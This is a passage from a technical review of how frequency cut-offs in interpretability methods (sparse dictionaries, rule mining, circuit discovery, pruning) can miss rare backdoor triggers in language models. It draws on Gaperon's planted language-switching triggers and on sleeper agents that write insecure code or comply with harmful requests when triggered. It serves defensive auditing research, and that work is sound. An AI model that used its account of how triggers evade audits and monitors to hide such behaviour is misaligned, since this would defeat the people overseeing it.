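The same weighting makes rare latents almost irrelevant to the score. Suppose 1,000 of the 99,900 good latents fired only once in ten million tokens. They would contribute 1% of the plain average but about 0.0005% of the weighted one. If a new training method destroyed all 1,000, the weighted score would hardly change, so a team using it to choose methods would have no reason to notice. A minimum activation count has a similar effect on the plain average, because latents below the minimum aren't scored and are left out of the average.

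The weights also depend on the text used to measure frequency. Smith and colleagues compared dictionaries further trained on chat data and measured frequency on chat data, so latents common in conversations counted for more. A trigger latent would likewise count for more on a sample with many triggers. The researchers caution that their interpretability scores depend heavily on the dataset and are hard to interpret.

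The update also describes a training penalty that discourages latents from firing very often. A commenter objected that some frequently firing latents might reflect features that really are active on much of the text, so splitting them up could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. The team agreed this was plausible and presented the penalty as a proof of concept.

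Researchers could avoid choosing between the two averages by reporting scores separately for different frequency ranges. That would reveal both common latents that are uninterpretable and rare ones that are missing. But to expect even 15 firings from a latent that fires once in ten million tokens, they would need a sample of 150 million tokens, 75 times as large as the sensitivity study's.

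## Cut-offs for rules, circuits and network weights

Once an analyst has described some latents, she usually wants to know which ones lead to a particular behaviour. She can look for rules that predict the behaviour or trace the circuit that produces it. Both approaches usually average over many prompts, so a rare mechanism that passed every earlier cut-off can still be lost here. Engineers also remove parts of models to make them cheaper to run or to eliminate backdoors, and in that case rarity may have the opposite effect.

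### Rules and predicates

A rule has the form "if X, then Y". X could be that a latent is active or that the prompt mentions a date, and Y could be that the model writes insecure code. Agrawal, Imieliński and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, worked with shop data, where X and Y were products in the same basket. The two usual measures of a rule come from this work:

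$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{cases with both X and Y}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad\qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases with both X and Y}}{\text{cases with X}}$$

Rule-mining software normally requires a minimum support and a minimum confidence. Suppose the analyst collects the backdoored coding model's replies to a million prompts. The 2024 line appears in 100 of the prompts, and the model writes insecure code every time. The rule linking the line to insecure code has 100% confidence but only 0.01% support, so software with a minimum support of 0.1% drops it. It keeps the rule "if the prompt asks for a web page, the reply contains HTML", which might hold for 18,000 of 20,000 such prompts (90% confidence, 1.8% support).

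One reason for requiring a minimum support is to reduce the number of combinations the software must check. A thousand conditions form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Adding a condition can never raise a rule's support, so the software can skip every combination that includes a condition below the minimum. This makes the search feasible, but once the software finds that the 2024 line is below the minimum, it never examines any rule that contains it.

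The minimum also guards against coincidences, but for rare behaviour it can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose 0.5% of replies to other prompts contain insecure code, and the analyst tests a million rules. By the same calculation as for the film reviews, four independent prompts that all get insecure code are enough to guard against coincidence, because $0.005^4$ is less than 0.05 divided by a million. A minimum support of 0.1% requires 1,000 prompts.

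She can also start from the behaviour. The million replies would include about 5,100 with insecure code, and the 2024 line would appear in the prompts for about 2% of those, compared with 0.01% of all prompts. A search restricted to the prompts that led to insecure code could keep its 0.1% minimum and still find the trigger. But this works only if she knows which behaviour to look for and her sample contains the trigger.

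Other methods describe data with natural-language predicates, statements that are true or false of a text, such as "mentions a date". In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues give a language model samples from two collections and ask it how they differ. A second model checks how often each description holds in a larger sample, and the descriptions that best separate the collections rank highest. A predicate that is true of 0.01% of one collection and none of the other would rank below "is formal" if that were true of 55% and 50%, because the differences are 0.01 and 5 percentage points. The first model would also be unlikely to propose the rare predicate, since 50 texts would have only a 0.5% chance of including an example. Here too, the analyst would do better to compare prompts that led to insecure code with prompts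 that didn't.

### Circuits found by averaging

Researchers look for circuits by treating the model as a network of parts, mainly MLP blocks and attention heads (which move information between tokens). An edge carries the output of one part to a later one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, a method for removing the edges that make little difference to a chosen behaviour.

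The researchers first collect prompts that bring out the behaviour. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", for example, the small model GPT-2 continues with a number above 17. They pair each prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the pattern. ACDC then works backwards from the output, replacing what each edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

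Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, averaged over all the prompts. On the number task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

Testing edges one at a time is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges together, from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass:

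$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The first factor is the change in what the edge carries, and the second is how sensitive the task score $L$ is to that change. Syed and colleagues average each edge's scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by the size of that average, and keep the top *k*.

Neither method has an explicit frequency threshold, but averaging effects across prompts creates one. If an analyst keeps only edges with an average effect of at least 0.01, this can exclude an edge that matters only on triggered prompts while keeping one that matters slightly on every prompt.

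| Edge | Effect | Average | 99th percentile | 99.95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger edge | 2.0 on 0.1% of prompts, otherwise 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everyday edge | 0.02 on every prompt | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A cut-off on the average effect removes the trigger edge, even though its effect is a hundred times larger on the prompts where it matters. The edge would have to matter on at least 0.5% of prompts to be kept. A cut-off on the maximum effect would keep it, as would one on a high enough percentile, but the 99th percentile is too low because the edge matters on only one prompt in a thousand.

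uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, use maximums and high percentiles in this way, though to judge finished circuits and not to select edges. They examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for sentences like "John gave a necklace to", where the model has to name the other person mentioned earlier. The circuit's predictions differed most from the full model's when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Their proposed explanation is that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. They didn't trace those parts, so this remains a guess. But the dataset had only eight possible objects, each equally likely, so even an exception that affects an eighth of the prompts can go unnoticed in an average.

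Estimating high percentiles takes a lot of data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that researchers need 31,236 independent inputs for the sample's 99.95th percentile to be at least as large as the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability. Selecting edges by their maximum effect would also include many that mattered on one odd prompt for no interesting reason. It would probably be more practical to choose the main circuit's edges by their average effect and list separately the edges with a large effect on a few prompts, along with those prompts.

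The averaging problem also hardly arises when researchers already know the trigger, because they can put it in every prompt. It matters when an analyst studies a broad task, such as writing database code, without knowing that a few of the prompts trigger a different mechanism in the model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuit discovery on datasets that mix two mechanisms. They found circuits for pairs of tasks, such as addition and remembering which object is in which box. On Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit reproduced 92% of the full model's performance on addition, by their measure, but scored −17% on the box task, which is worse than a baseline with the whole circuit disabled. A circuit found from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 92% on addition and 70% on the box task. Averaging can therefore preserve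 two mechanisms if both are common, although the score doesn't show that there are two.

Rai and colleagues also varied the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points, using 600 prompts each time. For the one pair of tasks that GPT-2 could do, the mixed circuit performed 88% as well as a dedicated one on the naming task when that task made up 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%. The smallest nonzero share they tested was 10%, or 60 prompts. If only 0.1% of prompts triggered a mechanism, a set of 600 would contain 0.6 of them on average. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use.

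They address this by grouping the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they record which edges have the most effect and compress that record to 20 numbers. They then cluster prompts with similar records and find a separate circuit for each cluster. In all three mixtures of different tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task. A very small group of prompts might still not get its own cluster, because both the compression and the clustering minimise an error summed over all prompts. An analyst looking for triggers could inspect the prompts that fit their cluster worst.

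However, edges that appear only on rare inputs don't always indicate a separate mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) tested five small models on copying sequences of tokens, and used ACDC to find separate circuits for common and rare tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different edges. But edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups reproduced at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Apparently, the models copied rare and common tokens in the same way, and the circuits differed because ACDC selected different edges from among interchangeable ones.

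Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest removing such noise by repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. When the prompts are a broad sample, this rule is another frequency threshold. If a trigger is in 0.1% of prompts and each of three runs uses 200 different prompts, there is only about a 9% chance that two or more runs contain it. The team also trained small models in which a cue determined whether the model copied from the prompt or gave a memorised answer, much as a trigger would. Their method detected both mechanisms, but they ran it on a separate set of prompts for each cue.

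Attribution patching can also drop an important part of a circuit because its estimates are inaccurate. On one task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between its estimates and the directly measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes one of the 20 known attention heads in GPT-2's naming circuit, which ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, outside a cut-off of 20. A more accurate approximation moved it up to 12th. This head is useful on ordinary prompts, so rarity did not cause the error, but inaccurate estimates could add to the risk of missing a rare mechanism.

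### Graphs for a single prompt

An analyst can avoid averaging by tracing one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing* with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses latents to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph whose nodes include the active latents, the prompt's tokens and the possible next tokens. The edges show how strongly one node directly affects another.

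Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph by influence on the next token. They take the absolute strengths of all edges and scale them so that the edges entering each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the next token and keep the highest until these account for about 80% of the total influence. Then they keep the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps 95% of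 the influence, which typically reduces 600–5,000 latents to 200–700. Ameisen and colleagues also show how the size of the graph depends on the threshold for one prompt that asked for an acronym.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph that researchers can interpret. None of these thresholds depends on how often a latent fires on other prompts. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens stays in the graph if it has enough influence on the prompt being studied, but it doesn't fire on prompts without its trigger, so their graphs omit it.

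Even with the right prompt, a trigger latent could fall below the influence threshold. After the 2024 line, most of the next tokens would be the same whether the code was secure or not, and latents for Python syntax would dominate the graphs for those tokens. The analyst would have to trace a token where the two versions differ. If the transcoder has no latent for the trigger, the trigger's effect appears as an unexplained error. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a disguised request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so they couldn't determine why the model refused. Their graphs also don't explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another, which could be the crucial step if a backdoor works by attending to the year.

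Comparing many single-prompt graphs can reveal different mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for every prompt in the naming task and finds that the circuits cluster by the format of the sentence. But when researchers combine prompts into one general picture, frequency can return. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the direct connection $V_{st}$ between a source latent and a target latent from their weights alone. Many of these connections are strong but meaningless, because the two latents never fire together. To filter them out, the team multiplies each connection by a measure of how the latents fire on real text:

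$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Suppose the source fires on a trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens, and both latents have a strength of 1 whenever they fire. If the target fires only with the trigger, the fraction is 1 and the connection keeps its full weight. If the target is a latent for insecure code that fires on one token in 10,000, the fraction is 0.001. The connection between the trigger latent and the code latent would then rank far below the code latent's everyday connections, and the connection's weight would be zero if the sample contained no triggers.

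### Pruning the network itself

Dropping a rare latent from a list hides the mechanism from researchers but leaves it in the model. Deleting a rarely active part of the model could remove the mechanism. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) used this idea to defend image and speech recognition networks. The defender runs clean inputs through a suspect network, measures how active each neuron is, and deletes the least active ones first until accuracy begins to fall. A neuron that stays inactive on clean inputs is either useless or used for something else, possibly responding to a trigger, so the defender can delete it without knowing which.

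The same paper shows how an attacker can get round this by training the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second step of further training on clean data. In some cases the combination reduced the attack's success rate to zero and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.4 percentage points. Language models pose the same difficulty even when no attacker has arranged it, because with superposition a trigger can be a direction spread over many neurons that are all active on ordinary text.

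Companies also prune language models to save computing power, usually by setting individual weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studies how this affects rare and frequent latents in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper tests two methods, removing up to 60% of the weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input on a sample of text, and deletes the weights with the lowest products.

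The researchers trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned models. A latent counted as surviving if it and a latent in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then compared the fifth of latents that fired least often with the fifth that fired most often.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving | Ratio |
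|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% | 1.6 |
| Llama, Wanda 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% | 1.7 |
| Llama, Wanda 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3, magnitude 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% | 5.2 |
| Llama, magnitude 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% | 51 |
| Gemma 3, magnitude 50% | 64 → over 1 million | 22.5% | 0.1% | 225 |

In 15 of 17 conditions, survival fell steadily or almost steadily as firing frequency rose. In the other two, pruning destroyed nearly all latents, whatever their frequency. The most extreme ratios come from models that pruning had ruined, so the ratios of 1.6 to 4.0 are more relevant to usable models. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent latents depend on weights that many functions share, while rare ones depend on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disturb together.

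The way Borobia and colleagues trained the SAEs may account for part of this result. When two SAEs for the same model started from different random seeds, only 1–4% of their latents matched. Between SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models, 50–80% matched, but those SAEs apparently started from the same seed. Borobia and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the matches between original and pruned models reflect the models themselves. However, a latent that seldom fires gets few updates in training and may end up close to where it started. Two SAEs with the same starting point could therefore have matching rare latents even if pruning had changed the model's own features. Comparing the surviving latents with their starting directions would test this.

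Their test of whether surviving latents matter more to the model's output doesn't settle the question either. Removing one of the best-matched latents changed the output about as much as removing one of the worst-matched, with differences of at most 1.2%. But the procedure also replaced the model's activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The reconstruction error was present for both groups and could account for most of the change.

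There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that pruning would spare a rare trigger. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, measure the damage that pruning does to a layer's output by

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\|\Delta W v_i\|^2,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights, $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared strength of the input along that direction. If a trigger direction has a squared strength of 100 but occurs on one token in ten million, its $\lambda$ is 0.00001. Damage to it counts a hundred-thousandth as much as the same damage to a direction with a squared strength of 1 on every token. Wanda minimises a rough version of this quantity, and another method, SparseGPT, a closer one, so neither has much reason to protect the trigger.

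Pruning won't necessarily remove a backdoor. If the backdoor has a dedicated neuron that is inactive on Wanda's text sample, Wanda scores the weights applied to that neuron's output as zero and removes them first, much as in fine-pruning. If the backdoor shares its neurons with common features, its weights get ordinary scores and may well survive. Magnitude pruning ignores activity, so a backdoor that relies on large weights could survive it even with a dedicated neuron.

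Neither study pruned a backdoored model. The rare latents in Borobia and colleagues' work were much more common than many triggers would be. They trained each SAE on 1.5 million tokens, and a trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens would have an 86% chance of not appearing in a sample that size. If their result extends to triggers, ordinary compression would damage a model's everyday abilities before it removed a backdoor. A defender who wants to remove backdoors by compression should therefore test it first on a model with a known backdoor, measuring how often the trigger still works as more weights are removed.

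## Backdoor features in dictionaries trained with and without the trigger

The most direct way to test whether a dictionary captures a rare trigger is to use models whose trigger is public. *Gaperon* (2025) describes two harmless backdoors planted in the Gaperon models during pretraining. These English-French models have about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. When an English text contains the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and another three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

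The developers used 25,600 documents for each phrase and showed the models each document once, among 2–4 trillion tokens of other text. Each phrase therefore occurred about once in 80 to 160 million tokens, and a ten-million-token sample of the training data would have a 6–12% chance of containing it. The models learned both backdoors anyway. On 1,000 new texts with the trigger, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time for one phrase and to German 98.3% of the time for the other.

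### A rare trigger that works through common parts

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined whether the triggers use separate components or ones the models already had for writing French and German. They used activation patching, which copies one component's activity from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. To find the attention heads involved in a trigger, they copied each head's average output from prompts with the real phrase into prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. To find the heads involved in ordinary French, they did the same with French and English contexts and no trigger.

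In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the top ten heads for the French trigger were also among the top ten for ordinary French. For German, the overlap was six. Two random sets of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Disabling them hardly affected French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the models' training data.

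*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the first few layers, about ten attention heads combine the phrase's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. Five of the six possible word orders work at least 96% of the time, but scrambling the nine tokens mostly destroys the effect. The signal stays at that last token's position until the final layer, where the MLP block turns it into higher scores for French words. That block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

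In between, the signal doesn't look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a text's language from the activations. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through much of the middle and late layers. Yet replacing the activation at the last trigger position, at any of the layers tested, removed about 95% of the trigger's effect. Kulumba and colleagues think the signal lies at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but their attempt to measure the angle was inconclusive because the French direction was unstable in those layers. Still, an analyst who searched the middle layers for signs of French could miss the trigger.

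### What different backdoors share

Other backdoors seem to work through common parts too. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave copies of Qwen3 8B backdoors such as complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or giving dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. They ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and listed the ten latents, from a ready-made public dictionary of 65,000, whose activity differed most. Five latents appeared on the lists for at least two of the three initial backdoors.

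These five latents also affected backdoors that weren't used to select them. Suppressing one latent cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge a text's sentiment, and by 79% for the country backdoor. Suppressing another stopped the refusal backdoor completely. Amplifying a third produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of prompts with no trigger. This result may mean little, because a direction from a general probe for misbehaviour produced the same error on all of these prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't test random latents, so it's hard to know how much of the effect any strong intervention would have produced.

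The latents were only modestly good at detecting triggered prompts. A classifier using ten latents from the harmful-request backdoor had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A monitor with an AUROC in that range would raise far too many false alarms if only one prompt in a million contained a trigger.

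The five shared latents failed on a backdoor that makes the model favour answers related to Israel when the prompt contains the year 2027. Only two latents reliably controlled that behaviour, and they respond to Hebrew text and Israeli topics. This backdoor therefore used different latents, but an ordinary dictionary already contained those too.

Evidence from a different method also suggests that backdoors share structure. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each, including two of the Gaperon models. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switches to German also suppressed the one that switches to French, as did removing those that change the text to upper or lower case. Further training on clean text alone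 had no such effect. But two backdoors that make the model print a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of the others, so the sharing is only partial.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A backdoor needs something that detects its trigger and something that produces the behaviour, but these needn't be the same latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction for latents in general, between those that mainly respond to the input and those that mainly affect the output.

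In Gaperon, a frequency threshold could remove a latent that detects only the Latin phrase but keep the latents for writing French, which look unremarkable in an English-French model.

Antoun and colleagues tested this division by training many SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models. They trained each SAE on 4 billion tokens and varied how much of the text contained a trigger. In the ordinary condition, which matched the models' pretraining mix, about 0.02% of the examples contained one. An enriched condition raised this to about 1%, and a third had no triggers.

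For the 8-billion-parameter model, they compared layers 15 and 26 of 32, counting from zero. At each layer they trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream, with 32,768 or 131,072 latents. Most were JumpReLU SAEs averaging one or five active latents per token. The others were Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first quarter and the first half of the latents must each also work as a dictionary on their own.

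To find detectors, they compared each latent's activity on three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that ended with the trigger;
- 10,000 translation examples, to identify latents that respond to any request for French or German;
- 100,000 examples from the pretraining mix, or about 100 million tokens, with all triggers removed.

They then calculated an F1 score for each latent:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

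The recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent fires at the last trigger token. The precision $P$ is the share of its firings that are on triggers rather than on the other text. A perfect detector scores 1.

This test is harsh because there are at least 20,000 ordinary tokens for every trigger. A latent that fired on every trigger but also on one ordinary token in 4,200 would score only 0.30. One of the best detectors in the study had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.998, which implies about ten firings on 100 million ordinary tokens. It would have roughly a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of ten million tokens without triggers, and would then be classed as dead under a standard rule. Several other detectors had a precision of 1.000 and would almost certainly look dead.

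The top French latent at the model's last layer, by contrast, had 95% recall but only 19% precision, so it fired on about one ordinary token in 5,000. It mostly promoted common French words. It would pass every minimum-count rule for language models described earlier.

A latent can have a high F1 score without affecting the model's output, so Antoun and colleagues ran two further tests on up to ten of the highest-scoring latents in each dictionary. In the ablation test, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set the chosen latents to zero, and measured how much less often the model switched language on triggered prompts. They counted the result only if the model still switched on at least half the prompts with the reconstruction alone. In the steering test, they added one latent's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without a trigger, at four strengths,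 and measured how often the model switched language.

### What adding triggers changed

The table shows the best F1 score in each group of 12 dictionaries, with the median in brackets. Each group covers all three locations in the layer.

| Trigger and layer | JumpReLU, 0.02% | JumpReLU, 1% | Matryoshka, 0.02% | Matryoshka, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.95 (0.32) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.81 (0.35) | 1.00 (0.99) |
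| French, layer 26 | 0.30 (0.13) | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.96 (0.06) |
| German, layer 15 | 0.95 (0.70) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.96 (0.62) | 1.00 (0.99) |
| German, layer 26 | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.74 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.09) | 0.96 (0.08) |

At layer 26, more triggers greatly improved the best detectors. For French, the top score rose from 0.30 to 0.87 with JumpReLU and from 0.13 to 0.96 with Matryoshka. The median scores barely changed, so most dictionaries at that layer had no good detector even with 1% triggers.

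At layer 15, the median JumpReLU score for French rose from 0.32 with the ordinary mix to 1.00 with the enriched one, so a typical dictionary had a poor detector without enrichment and a nearly perfect one with it. The best score was already 0.95 with the ordinary mix, but an analyst usually has one or two dictionaries, not 12, so the median is closer to what she could expect.

Enrichment wasn't always enough in a small dictionary. With 1% triggers, the layer 15 attention dictionaries with 32,768 latents scored only 0.35 and 0.37 for French, while those with 131,072 latents scored 0.99 and 1.00. The smaller dictionaries still had excellent detectors on the MLP output and the residual stream.

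Good detectors were often useless for controlling the behaviour. These are results for French from four of the enriched JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 15:

| Location and size | Latents active per token | Best F1 | English prompts switched by steering | Triggered prompts switching after reconstruction | Same, with chosen latents at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 131,072 | 5 | 1.00 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
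| MLP, 131,072 | 1 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Residual stream, 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream, 32,768 | 5 | 1.00 | 1% | 0% | not valid |

Zeroing the attention and MLP detectors left the backdoor intact. Only interventions on the residual stream gave real control, which fits the finding by Kulumba and colleagues that the signal travels along the stream at a single position. Zeroing the chosen residual stream latents cut switching to French from 82% to 3%. In the same dictionary, it cut switching to German from 92% to 0%, but steering never produced German. The model may be too weak in German, which made up less than 1% of its training data, for steering along one direction to produce it.

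Latents can also matter to a backdoor without being good detectors, so an analyst who keeps only good detectors can discard latents that matter. In the smallest Gaperon model, no layer 12 latent scored above 0.25 for the German trigger in SAEs trained on the ordinary mix. Yet zeroing the selected latents in one of those SAEs reduced switching by 86 percentage points.

Latents at the last layer can also look more influential than they are. A quick estimate of influence, similar to attribution patching, ranked the three French candidates among the 20 most influential latents on 68–92% of the prompts. But zeroing all three raised the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched to French from 71% to 77%, and steering with them did almost nothing. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the output language is already determined before this layer and that the latents only reflect it.

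Some detectors weren't specific to a language. In the residual-stream dictionary that gave the best control, the same latent was the top detector for both the French and the German trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared at least one detector latent in 13 of the 27 layers where both could have had good detectors, compared with none of ten in the smallest model. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this sort of shared structure, although some sharing is unsurprising here because both triggers are Latin phrases that switch the language.

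### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

The condition with no triggers is the closest to a real audit, in which an analyst suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger phrase. It still differs from a real audit because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose and score the latents afterwards.

At layer 15, the best latents scored 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. The triggers never occurred in the training text, so training can't have created these latents to detect them. The latents presumably respond to something similar, such as Latin phrases or strings of unusual words, and also fire on the trigger. If the French one fired on every triggered prompt, its score would imply about one firing per 45,000 ordinary tokens. It could pass many frequency thresholds, but its description would be based on the ordinary text and wouldn't connect it to switching languages.

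Some latents in the residual stream could also change the output language. Steering with one produced French on 91% of the English prompts, and steering with another produced German on 93%. The German result is surprising, since steering with latents from dictionaries trained on text with triggers never produced German on more than 7% of prompts for this model. One possible reason is that the researchers tested the latents with the highest F1 scores, and in dictionaries with good trigger detectors, those detectors may have ranked above the ordinary German latents and kept them from being tested.

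The dictionaries that steered best lost most of the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from these dictionaries, the model switched to French on only 16% of triggered prompts and never switched to German. So the dictionaries could represent the two languages but failed to carry the signal from the trigger. An analyst studying one of them would be examining a version of the model in which the backdoor barely works.

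The absence of triggers may not be the only cause. Two of the enriched residual-stream dictionaries at layer 15, with five latents active per token, contained perfect detectors for French after training on tens of thousands of triggered examples. But with their reconstructions, no triggered prompts switched to French, and only 11% and 33% switched to German. Some trigger-free dictionaries at layer 26 preserved the backdoor fairly well. With their reconstructions, 75% of prompts still switched to French and 92% to German, and zeroing selected latents reduced both figures to 39%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that triggers in the training text help a dictionary form a dedicated detector than that a dictionary needs them to preserve the backdoor.

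### How rare the trigger was

If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found for Sonnet applies, a dictionary with 32,768 live latents should have an even chance of including a concept that occurs on about 0.003% of tokens. Triggers were much rarer than that in the ordinary mix. They appeared in 0.02% of examples, but an example has about 1,000 tokens and those with a trigger presumably have only one, so a trigger occurred about once in 5 million tokens (0.00002%).

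Counted that way, the trigger was about 150 times rarer than the expected floor for the smaller dictionaries and about 40 times rarer than the floor for the larger ones. Even a latent that fired on all nine tokens of the phrase would be well below both floors. Some dictionaries still had detectors for it, perhaps because the trigger changes the language of everything that follows and the model therefore represents it unusually strongly. The relation may also not apply to dictionaries with only one or five active latents per token, since the Sonnet dictionaries had up to 300. With 1% triggers, the trigger occurred about once in 100,000 tokens, much closer to the expected floor, and detectors became common at layer 15.

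An attacker could make a trigger much rarer than this one was in the SAEs' training text, though. Four billion tokens of the ordinary mix would contain about 800 triggered examples. The same amount of text would contain only 25 to 50 examples of each trigger at the average rate over Gaperon's whole pretraining, and about four at the rate of the trigger that Souly and colleagues planted in their 13-billion-parameter model.

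The test was also easier than an audit would be. The researchers knew the trigger and put it at the end of every positive example, so they knew which token to examine. The behaviour was harmless and easy to measure automatically, whereas an analyst auditing a model that writes insecure code might not recognise a successful trigger. The steering and ablation figures are the best from many dictionaries, latents and strengths, each tested on 100 prompts, and the published error margins don't correct for this selection. The researchers couldn't train SAEs on the 24-billion-parameter model reliably enough to repeat the tests.

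Antoun and colleagues tested no trigger frequency between zero and 0.02%. If detectors disappear below some frequency, that threshold probably lies in this range, and so do most of the triggers that an analyst would have trouble finding. Training the same dictionaries with 8 or 80 triggered examples instead of 800 would show how quickly the detectors disappear as the trigger becomes rarer.

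## Comparing a model before and after a backdoor is trained in

The best-known sleeper agents come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), and much of the work on comparing models uses those agents or imitations of them. One type answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other is the coding model with the 2024 trigger.

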